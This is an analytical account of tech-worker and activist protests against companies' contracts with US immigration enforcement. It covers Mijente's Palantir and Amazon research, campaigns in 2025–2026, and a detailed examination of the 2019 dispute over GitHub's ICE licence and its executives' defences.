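Mijente's largest contribution in 2018 was research. On 23 October it published *Who's Behind ICE?* with two legal advocacy groups, the National Immigration Project and the Immigrant Defense Project. The three groups had commissioned the work from Empower LLC, a research firm that drew on contracting records, congressional testimony and agreements between agencies, according to Axios' *Amazon, Palantir play "key" role in immigration enforcement*.

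*New Report Exposes Tech & Data Companies Behind ICE*, written for Mijente by Chavez (2019), traces personal data from the places that collect it to the immigration officers who use it. Palantir's software lets immigration agents search local, state and federal databases and build profiles of people and their relatives. Police departments that use Palantir's systems can end up supplying ICE with information even where the city has decided not to cooperate. Much of this runs on servers rented from Amazon, including Palantir's case management system for ICE. Amazon also held Homeland Security's biometric records on 230 million identities, mostly fingerprints but including 36.5 million face records. Chavez adds that about a tenth of the department's $44 billion budget went on managing data.

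Amazon held 204 federal authorisations to store government data, compared with 150 for Microsoft, 31 for Salesforce and 27 for Google, which shows why Microsoft and Salesforce were secondary targets. Like the approval in Microsoft's January blog post, these authorisations show how ready a company is to sell to the government, but they don't measure how much it does for ICE. The evidence against Amazon and Palantir is stronger where the researchers name particular systems. Neither company answered Axios's request for comment.

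Drawing on documents that Mijente released in 2019, Vice reported that ICE had used Palantir's software in a 2017 operation against relatives of children who had crossed the border, and had made 443 arrests. Contracts and official testimony can show what an agency bought and which databases connect, but they contain little information about how many arrests followed.

The groups recommended that cities and states end contracts that pass data to ICE, that researchers and the public look harder at Amazon and Palantir, and that technology employees keep speaking out against their companies' work for military, police and immigration agencies. The protests at Microsoft and Salesforce were four months old by then. Asked about the protests on Democracy Now!, Jacinta González of Mijente described workers "organizing against our employers" and said Mijente wanted to encourage them.

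### Refusing jobs

A few engineers protested against companies that did not employ them by turning down their recruiters. In August 2018 Anna Geiduschek, who worked at Dropbox, told a recruiter from Amazon's cloud business that she would not consider a job there until it stopped hosting Palantir. The recruiter replied "I honestly had no idea" and promised to tell the leadership. Jackie Luo, an engineer at Square, turned Google down over its plans for a censored search engine in China. Both posted their replies on Twitter. IEEE Spectrum's *Engineers Say “No Thanks” to Silicon Valley Recruiters, Citing Ethical Concerns* describes them as acting on their own initiative, though others used the #TechWontBuildIt hashtag for the same purpose. There were only "a handful" of such replies, according to Dr. John Sullivan's *Clashes Over Ethics At Major Tech Companies Are Causing Problems For Recruiters*.

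Mijente later turned the idea into a collective pledge for students, who promise not to work at Palantir while it works for ICE. Mijente's *Students vs ICE* reports more than 3,000 signers at over 35 campuses. Unlike staff who sign a letter, students have no employer to retaliate against them. The pledge can also put pressure on companies like Palantir whose own employees would not protest. But many signers would never have applied to Palantir or received an offer, so the total overstates the number of engineers the company lost. Mijente's campus campaign also targets Microsoft, Salesforce and Amazon, but the pledge names only Palantir.

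### How close the link was

Mijente and the Tech Workers Coalition worked together, more closely over time, on protests against Palantir. In May 2019, after Mijente released its documents, coalition members flooded Palantir's GitHub page with messages asking employees to stop work on projects for ICE. The two groups then stood outside Palantir's offices in New York and Washington with posters for the staff, and later that year they brought a larger group of organisations to the New York office. Vice says the coalition "frequently works with Mijente".

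The connection to the employees at Microsoft and Salesforce was much looser. The Microsoft letter does not name Mijente. An anonymous group of Microsoft workers issued a statement for the New York march, listing the organisations they were working with: Science for the People, Color of Change and NWDC Resistance, which campaigns against an immigration detention centre near Seattle. According to Ramirez, Microsoft workers had contacted Science for the People themselves, before it picketed a Microsoft shop in June. Geovanos, speaking for the coalition in July, said that the recent actions at the big companies were all independently organised. Employees who feared for their jobs had reason to hide their outside contacts, so Mijente's absence proves little by itself, but it is more telling because these workers did name three other allies.

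Mijente says that it commissioned its research at the start of the Trump administration, well before any of the letters, so its interest in technology companies was not a reaction to them. The best estimate for the start of its public campaign, No Tech for ICE, is August 2018, about two months after the Microsoft and Salesforce letters. Mijente's own pages date the campaign only to 2018, but a Guardian interview of March 2019 suggests a start around August. That date is consistent with Mijente signing the Palantir letter on 31 July, and with Franco's two articles that summer, neither of which mentions a campaign called No Tech for ICE.

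The slogan "No Tech for ICE" is older than Mijente's campaign. Protesters chanted it on 14 July 2018 at a Microsoft shop in Atlanta, where Science for the People and local members of the Democratic Socialists of America held a protest. The Tech Workers Coalition repeated it six days later in *Issue 9* (2018). Mijente may have adopted an existing phrase, or different groups may have come up with it separately, since it is an obvious one. Either way, an employee who used it that month was not necessarily following Mijente.

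Mijente's side of the alliance may have had more influence through the information it shared. Franco wrote that Amazon's workers understood their company's part in deportations only after learning from immigrants and activists, and that many then demanded that Amazon drop Palantir as a customer. If she is right, outsiders helped to shape what those employees asked for. She gives no details, though, and there is no similar account of the letters at Microsoft or Salesforce. She hoped that tech workers would take direction from immigrant activists, but nothing shows that Mijente directed the protests at either company.

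### The revival of 2025 and 2026

The methods of 2018 came back after Trump returned to office. In April 2025 ICE agreed to pay Palantir $30 million for "near real-time visibility" into migrants' movements. Weeks later, thirteen former employees publicly condemned the company's work with the administration, Michigan Public (2025) reported. Palantir is still Mijente's main target, as it was at Burning Man. Mijente joined dozens of other groups in a national campaign called Purge Palantir, and has since taken part in protests against the company in South Florida, where Palantir has moved to Aventura.

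In January 2026 a new appeal, ICEout.tech, spread among technology workers. It began after ICE agents shot and killed Renée Good, a US citizen, in Minneapolis on 7 January, and gained support after Border Patrol agents killed Alex Pretti, a nurse, there on 24 January. By 27 January more than 450 people from companies including Google, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Salesforce had signed, according to TechRepublic's *Hundreds of Tech Workers to CEOs* (2026). The signatories wanted their chief executives to call the White House and demand that ICE leave American cities, cancel all company contracts with the agency, and speak out against its violence.

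The letter resembled the Never Again pledge more than the letters of June 2018, because it brought together people from many companies. That makes it harder for any one employer to isolate the signers, but it also means each company has to answer only a few of its own staff. The demand that executives use their influence with the president was new, and it reflected how close some of them had become to him. The petition at Google that February targeted a single company, as the June 2018 letters had.

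The Tech Workers Coalition has been less prominent in this revival than it was in 2018. Its website advertised Circuit Breakers, a conference "by and for tech labor organizing" in New York on 17 and 18 October 2026. This suggests the group still prioritises general workplace organising over campaigning against any one contract.

Protesting has become riskier since the forums of 2018, when people already feared for their jobs. Tarnoff writes that in November 2019 Google fired four employees involved in organising, that it fired another in December, and that it cut back the staff meetings and open exchange of information that had helped the Maven campaign. Microsoft dismissed employees in 2025 over protests against its Israeli contract. The thirteen people who spoke out against Palantir did so after leaving the company. LeadDev's *Meet the tech workers taking a stand against ICE* (2026) describes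 employee power as "at a low ebb", and a threat to resign frightens managers less than it did when Franco recommended it.

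## GitHub's ICE licence: the letter, the resignations and the company's defence

GitHub's employees made their demand in October 2019, sixteen months after the letters at Microsoft and Salesforce. The sale they objected to was tiny, but the dispute went further than the earlier ones. Nadella and Benioff had mostly denied that their products were involved in family separation, whereas GitHub's chief executive, Nat Friedman, wrote a full defence of selling to ICE. Some employees also resigned, which Franco had thought executives feared.

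### What ICE bought

ICE first bought GitHub Enterprise Server, a code repository that customers run on their own machines, in April 2016, more than two years before Microsoft bought GitHub, and the purchase caused no controversy at the time, according to CRN's *Employees Demand Microsoft Cut GitHub's ICE Contract*. In a memo to staff that GitHub then published on its blog, Friedman said that ICE had bought the licence, and recently renewed it, through a reseller, and that the revenue was under $200,000. He said GitHub did no consulting for ICE and had "no visibility into how this software is being used", though it presumed that ICE's programmers were writing software with it.

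The memo doesn't name the reseller or date the renewal. Rose (2019), in *Communications related to Github Software and Anacapa Micro Products, Inc.*, a public-records request to ICE, says the contract was with Anacapa and was signed on 15 August 2019. The Los Angeles Times' *GitHub is trying to quell employee anger over its ICE contract* dates the renewal to 4 September. Both dates could be right if ICE placed its order with the reseller in August and GitHub booked the sale a few weeks later. Rose asked for ICE's correspondence with both companies, but ICE replied with a request for clarification and released no documents.

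### The memo and the letter

Friedman sent the memo on Tuesday 8 October. *Here's How Github Justifies Making Money from ICE* (Shaw, 2019) reports that somebody passed it to Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, whose deputy director posted it on Twitter that evening. RAICES, which had refused Salesforce's money the year before, responded by asking GitHub's workers to "protest the hell out of this".

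Friedman wrote in his memo that executives had learned of the pending renewal in August, but an employee told the Washington Post that some staff had been meeting executives since July to oppose the contract. In the week before the memo, employees also warned executives that a donation would not be enough. Friedman still offered to donate $500,000 to nonprofits that support immigrants, and noted that this was more than the sale was worth.

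Employees circulated the open letter on the morning of Wednesday 9 October. In less than an hour, more than 150 of roughly 1,300 had signed, including a vice president. These figures come from an employee who opposed the contract, in the Washington Post report that NDTV republished. In the letter, the employees told the company to cancel the contract immediately, "no matter the cost", and rejected the donation: "We cannot offset human lives with money."

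By mid-November nearly a quarter of GitHub's employees had signed the letter, including half of the engineering department, according to Vice's *As GitHub's Conference Begins, Five Employees Resign Over ICE Contract*. That share was far larger than the 4 percent at Google or the 2 percent at Salesforce. But a company of 1,300 is easier to canvass than one of 30,000, and a quarter of GitHub was only about 325 people, roughly as many as had signed at Microsoft in 2018. GitHub still did not give way, which suggests that the share of employees who signed did not decide these disputes.

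### Friedman's argument, point by point

Friedman pointed out that ICE does several jobs. Besides enforcing immigration policies that he opposed, it investigates human trafficking, child exploitation, money laundering and cybercrime, and he said the software could be helping with any of these. A company that cut off all of ICE would cut off those investigators too. The passages of the employees' letter that newspapers printed don't address this. Jacinta González of Mijente did, in a statement quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *GitHub employees demand company cancel ICE contracts in open letter* (2019): "If you work for ICE, you're upholding this regime." Her statement treats the agency as a single body, which suits a campaign to isolate it, but leaves open who would supply the trafficking investigators with software.

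Friedman then argued that voters choose the officials who set policy under the rule of law, and that nobody elects technology companies. He concluded that a company should use its "corporate voice" against policies it dislikes, but should not "unplug technology services" when a government uses them in ways the company objects to. The employees called the policies "illegal and dehumanizing". This answers part of his argument, since he was asking for deference to lawful policy, but they didn't say who should judge whether the policies were legal.

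The argument doesn't fully support Friedman's conclusion, though. It is a good reason why no company should be able to stop an elected government from governing, but GitHub had no such power. Friedman told a staff meeting that ICE could turn to GitHub's competitors or to open-source alternatives, according to a Verge report on the leaked transcript, republished by techyes.pages.dev (2019). If he was right, the government could have carried on even if GitHub had declined to sell.

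Those alternatives did help his practical case. He wrote that cancelling the purchase would not persuade the Trump administration to change course, but that lawsuits, donations, public advocacy and Microsoft's resources might. He also argued that policymakers listen more to a company with "a seat at the table". The employees replied that GitHub had held that seat for over two years while the policies escalated, "with little to show for it", and that keeping the contract "does not improve our bargaining power with ICE". González said much the same of the technology executives who had met with Trump after his election.

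Friedman was probably right that losing one supplier would make little difference to ICE. But he gave no example of influence that GitHub had gained from the licence. His best evidence of corporate opposition was Microsoft's lawsuit to save DACA, the programme that protects people brought to the US as children without documentation. Microsoft could have sued without selling ICE anything.

The employees also objected to harm done "with the help of our labour", a reason for cancelling the licence that didn't depend on the results. A person can reasonably refuse to contribute to something that will go ahead anyway. The memo comes closest to addressing this when it distinguishes consulting, which GitHub's own employees would have to carry out, from a tool that other programmers use for their own work.

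Friedman's last argument was about privacy. Microsoft had licensed Word for more than three decades without demanding to know what customers wrote with it, and he thought it would be wrong for GitHub to make developers say what they were building. The printed parts of the letter contain no reply, but an obvious one is that GitHub already knew ICE was a customer and could drop it without inspecting its code. The privacy argument also weakened Friedman's assurance that GitHub takes action against any customer it finds breaking its terms or the law, because a company that can't see how its software is used, and thinks it wrong to ask, will find few violations.

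### Microsoft's part in the decision

At the same staff meeting, GitHub's executives said they had consulted Nadella, Brad Smith and Scott Guthrie, who ran Microsoft's cloud business. Friedman denied that Microsoft had pressed GitHub to keep the contract, but said it was important for the two leadership teams to agree on contracting policy. Microsoft had much more at stake than $200,000, because if GitHub dropped ICE on moral grounds, Microsoft's own employees could ask why Microsoft still sold to the agency.

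On Thursday 10 October, Microsoft employees published an open letter to management on GitHub, according to Chan's *Microsoft workers are asking the company to cancel its $8 million of contracts*. The employees wrote that the GitHub contract made "all of us working at Microsoft complicit" in the detention of immigrants. They stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation, the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft employees call to end GitHub ICE contract* reports. GeekWire adds that they wanted Microsoft to cancel all its contracts with ICE, which the news site Recode valued at more than $8 million. The dispute over GitHub's small licence had revived the main demand of the 2018 Microsoft letter.

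### The second defence

GitHub had promised to answer questions about ICE at a company-wide session on 11 October. Executives cancelled it and blamed employee leaks. In the email explaining this, the chief operating officer, Erica Brescia, reminded staff that they were all responsible for keeping internal information private. Executives had also planned to use an all-hands meeting on 24 October to present a staff survey showing that trust in the leadership had fallen, but they talked about sales and an upcoming conference instead. The company said it shared the results that day by other means.

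Brescia had meanwhile written to all staff on 22 October with a new argument. She said GitHub had learned from "a number of nonprofits and refugee advocates" that immigrants suffer from ICE's lack of technology, because case files go missing, notices of court dates don't arrive, and the wrong people are charged or deported. Barring ICE from GitHub, she wrote, "could actually hurt the very people we all want to help".

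Brescia didn't name the nonprofits, and RAICES, which represents immigrants, publicly denied that such groups were hoping for a better-equipped ICE: "We can assure you that's not the case." RAICES could speak only for itself and the groups it knew, so another organisation may have told GitHub what Brescia reported. It's plausible that bad records harm immigrants, but better software would also help ICE find and deport people, which her argument leaves out.

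Her argument is also hard to reconcile with Friedman's. He had said that ICE could easily get similar software elsewhere, in which case a refusal by GitHub would hardly affect immigrants. If ICE did depend on GitHub enough for a refusal to hurt immigrants, then GitHub had more influence over the agency than he had admitted.

In the same memo, Brescia wrote that GitHub believed, based on customer support requests, that ICE had set up the software in several divisions, including Homeland Security Investigations and the deportation arm, Enforcement and Removal Operations. Two weeks earlier, Friedman had told staff that GitHub had no visibility into how ICE used the product. The two statements are compatible, because GitHub could know which offices ran the software without knowing what their programmers were building. But employees now had good grounds for thinking that their work supported deportations,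 and the support requests showed that GitHub staff had been helping ICE run the product.

Opponents of the contract also disputed the impression that the renewal had simply arrived through a reseller, and circulated a fact sheet saying that GitHub's sales team had actively pursued it. The Los Angeles Times saw screenshots of an internal channel in which sales staff appeared to celebrate a "$56k upgrade at DHS ICE", congratulating four colleagues and adding a siren, a bald eagle and American flags. GitHub didn't directly answer the paper when asked whether the team had sought the business. The messages show that people at GitHub knew who the customer was and were pleased with the sale, but not that they had sought it. It is also unclear whether Friedman's figure included the $56,000.

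### The resignations and the cage

Sophie Haskins, a staff engineer, had privately given GitHub until the end of October to cancel the ICE contract. She resigned in the last week of the month, writing that the contract was "morally unacceptable" and that the company showed no sign of ending it. By 13 November at least four colleagues had also resigned. All five cited the contract and management's handling of it, one of Vice's sources said, though for some it was not the only reason. Axios' *Microsoft's GitHub attracts the spotlight amid controversy* mentions one worker who described ICE as the latest of several concerns.

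GitHub Universe, the company's main annual conference, opened that day in San Francisco, with more than 1,700 people expected. At least four speakers had withdrawn in the preceding weeks, some of them GitHub employees. Ada Rose Cannon, who worked on Samsung's web browser, announced that she would neither speak nor attend. Lily Dart, a British product researcher, pulled out of a related event in London. The withdrawals hurt GitHub in a way that signatures didn't, because a company holds such a conference to show that respected developers like its products.

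Shortly before Friedman's keynote, protesters gathered outside with a replica of the cages in which the government had held migrant children. The Tech Workers Coalition organised the protest, which it said was meant to support the GitHub employees who were trying to get the contract cancelled. Collective Action in Tech, a database of labour protests, lists 24 workers as taking part, alongside immigrant rights activists. The protesters and the employees wanted the same thing, unlike at the Salesforce rally of July 2018, where the crowd had demanded more than the employees had. González said Mijente was "proud of the workers at these companies", but didn't claim to have organised them.

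GitHub had not yet paid the promised $500,000 when the conference opened. In early December another employee, Don Goodman-Wilson, resigned in protest. As a developer advocate, he represented GitHub to outside programmers, and he wrote that he feared for his reputation if he kept defending the company. He also worried about "the erosion of GitHub's goodwill in the community".

By this point at least six of GitHub's 1,300 employees had resigned over about six weeks. That was a small loss, though more people than Microsoft or Salesforce is known to have lost over the 2018 contracts. There is no report that the resignations delayed any product.

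### Why outside developers cared

Goodwill matters more to GitHub than to most software companies. About 40 million developers used the service in 2019. According to Axios, this wide use accounts for much of GitHub's value to Microsoft, which had bought it for $7.5 billion. Many of these developers work, often unpaid, on open-source projects, whose code anyone may use and change. Their projects attract other programmers to the site, and employers then pay for tools that their staff already know. GitHub's business therefore depends partly on volunteers who maintain popular projects but are not its employees or, in many cases, its paying customers.

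Some of these developers had objected before the GitHub licence became an issue. In June 2018, soon after Microsoft announced that it was buying GitHub, more than 60 contributors signed an appeal titled *Tell Microsoft to drop ICE as a client or lose us as GitHub users*. It quoted Microsoft's blog post about Azure and facial recognition. According to Gizmodo, the signers warned that if Microsoft kept the ICE contract, "we will simply take our projects elsewhere".

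In a second appeal, in December 2019, signers asked GitHub to cancel its own ICE contract at once and to adopt a higher ethical standard for all its business, published in the same way as its terms of service. They argued that open source is about "inverting power structures", which they could not reconcile with supporting ICE. They also reminded GitHub that an open letter from developers four years earlier had got results. That letter, however, had complained about faults in the service, which GitHub could fix without offending another customer or Microsoft. DevClass' *Open source luminaries turn up spotlight on GitHub over ICE deal* reports nearly 400 signatures within days, including those of maintainers of important projects.

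The developers had in mind a recent success at Chef, a Seattle software company. Chef had defended its contract with ICE that September, then agreed not to renew it after protests that included the deletion of code from GitHub. It eventually gave up its business with both ICE and CBP. Deleting code can disrupt a company whose product relies on it, but losing a few projects would hardly affect GitHub, which mostly hosts other people's work.

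Leaving GitHub is also difficult. A project can copy its code and full history to another site quite easily, but its contributors and users may not follow, and a volunteer project needs them. The large community that made developers' trust valuable to GitHub also made it hard for any of them to leave. Vice's *The Open Source Community Is Calling on Github to 'Drop ICE'* reported that by July 2020 the appeal had more than 700 signatures, and some users' profiles displayed a cartoon of GitHub's cat mascot holding a heart marked "Drop ICE". These users embarrassed the company but kept their projects on its site.

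### The licence after 2019

Friedman ruled out a change of policy in June 2020, as protests over the police killing of George Floyd were spreading. Microsoft had just said it would not sell facial recognition to police for the time being. At a staff meeting, Friedman declared GitHub's support for Black Lives Matter, and the first question was whether the company would reconsider its contracts with ICE and other law enforcement agencies. "Respectfully, we're not going to be reconsidering this," he replied, according to the Los Angeles Times' *After GitHub CEO backs Black Lives Matter, workers demand an end to ICE contract* (2020).

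Friedman repeated that ICE would only switch to a competitor if GitHub dropped it. When Josh Nichols, a senior engineer, asked how the company squared its stance on racism with its business with ICE, Friedman said that investing in policy changes achieved more than turning customers away. He compared his disagreement with staff to disagreements between husband and wife, and at least four employees called the comparison ridiculous in the company's chat. Keith Ballinger, the vice president of engineering, made Brescia's argument again. He said his wife's unpaid legal work had taught him that keeping technology from ICE "actively harms" asylum seekers.

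GitHub was still supplying ICE in July 2020. No public record shows whether the agency later renewed the licence, replaced it or let it lapse. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that supports open-source projects, still lists the contract as one reason for developers to leave GitHub. Its page has been updated since 2025 but relies on an article from January 2020, so it isn't evidence that the contract is still running.

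GitHub has since become part of Microsoft's CoreAI division, and its sales to the government may now be harder to tell apart from the parent company's. In April 2026 ICE placed a one-year order for Microsoft enterprise licences and support through the reseller Dell Federal Systems. The order is worth up to $27.8 million, about 140 times as much as the GitHub licence that the employees resigned over. GitHub doesn't appear in the contract summary on HigherGov, a database of government purchasing.
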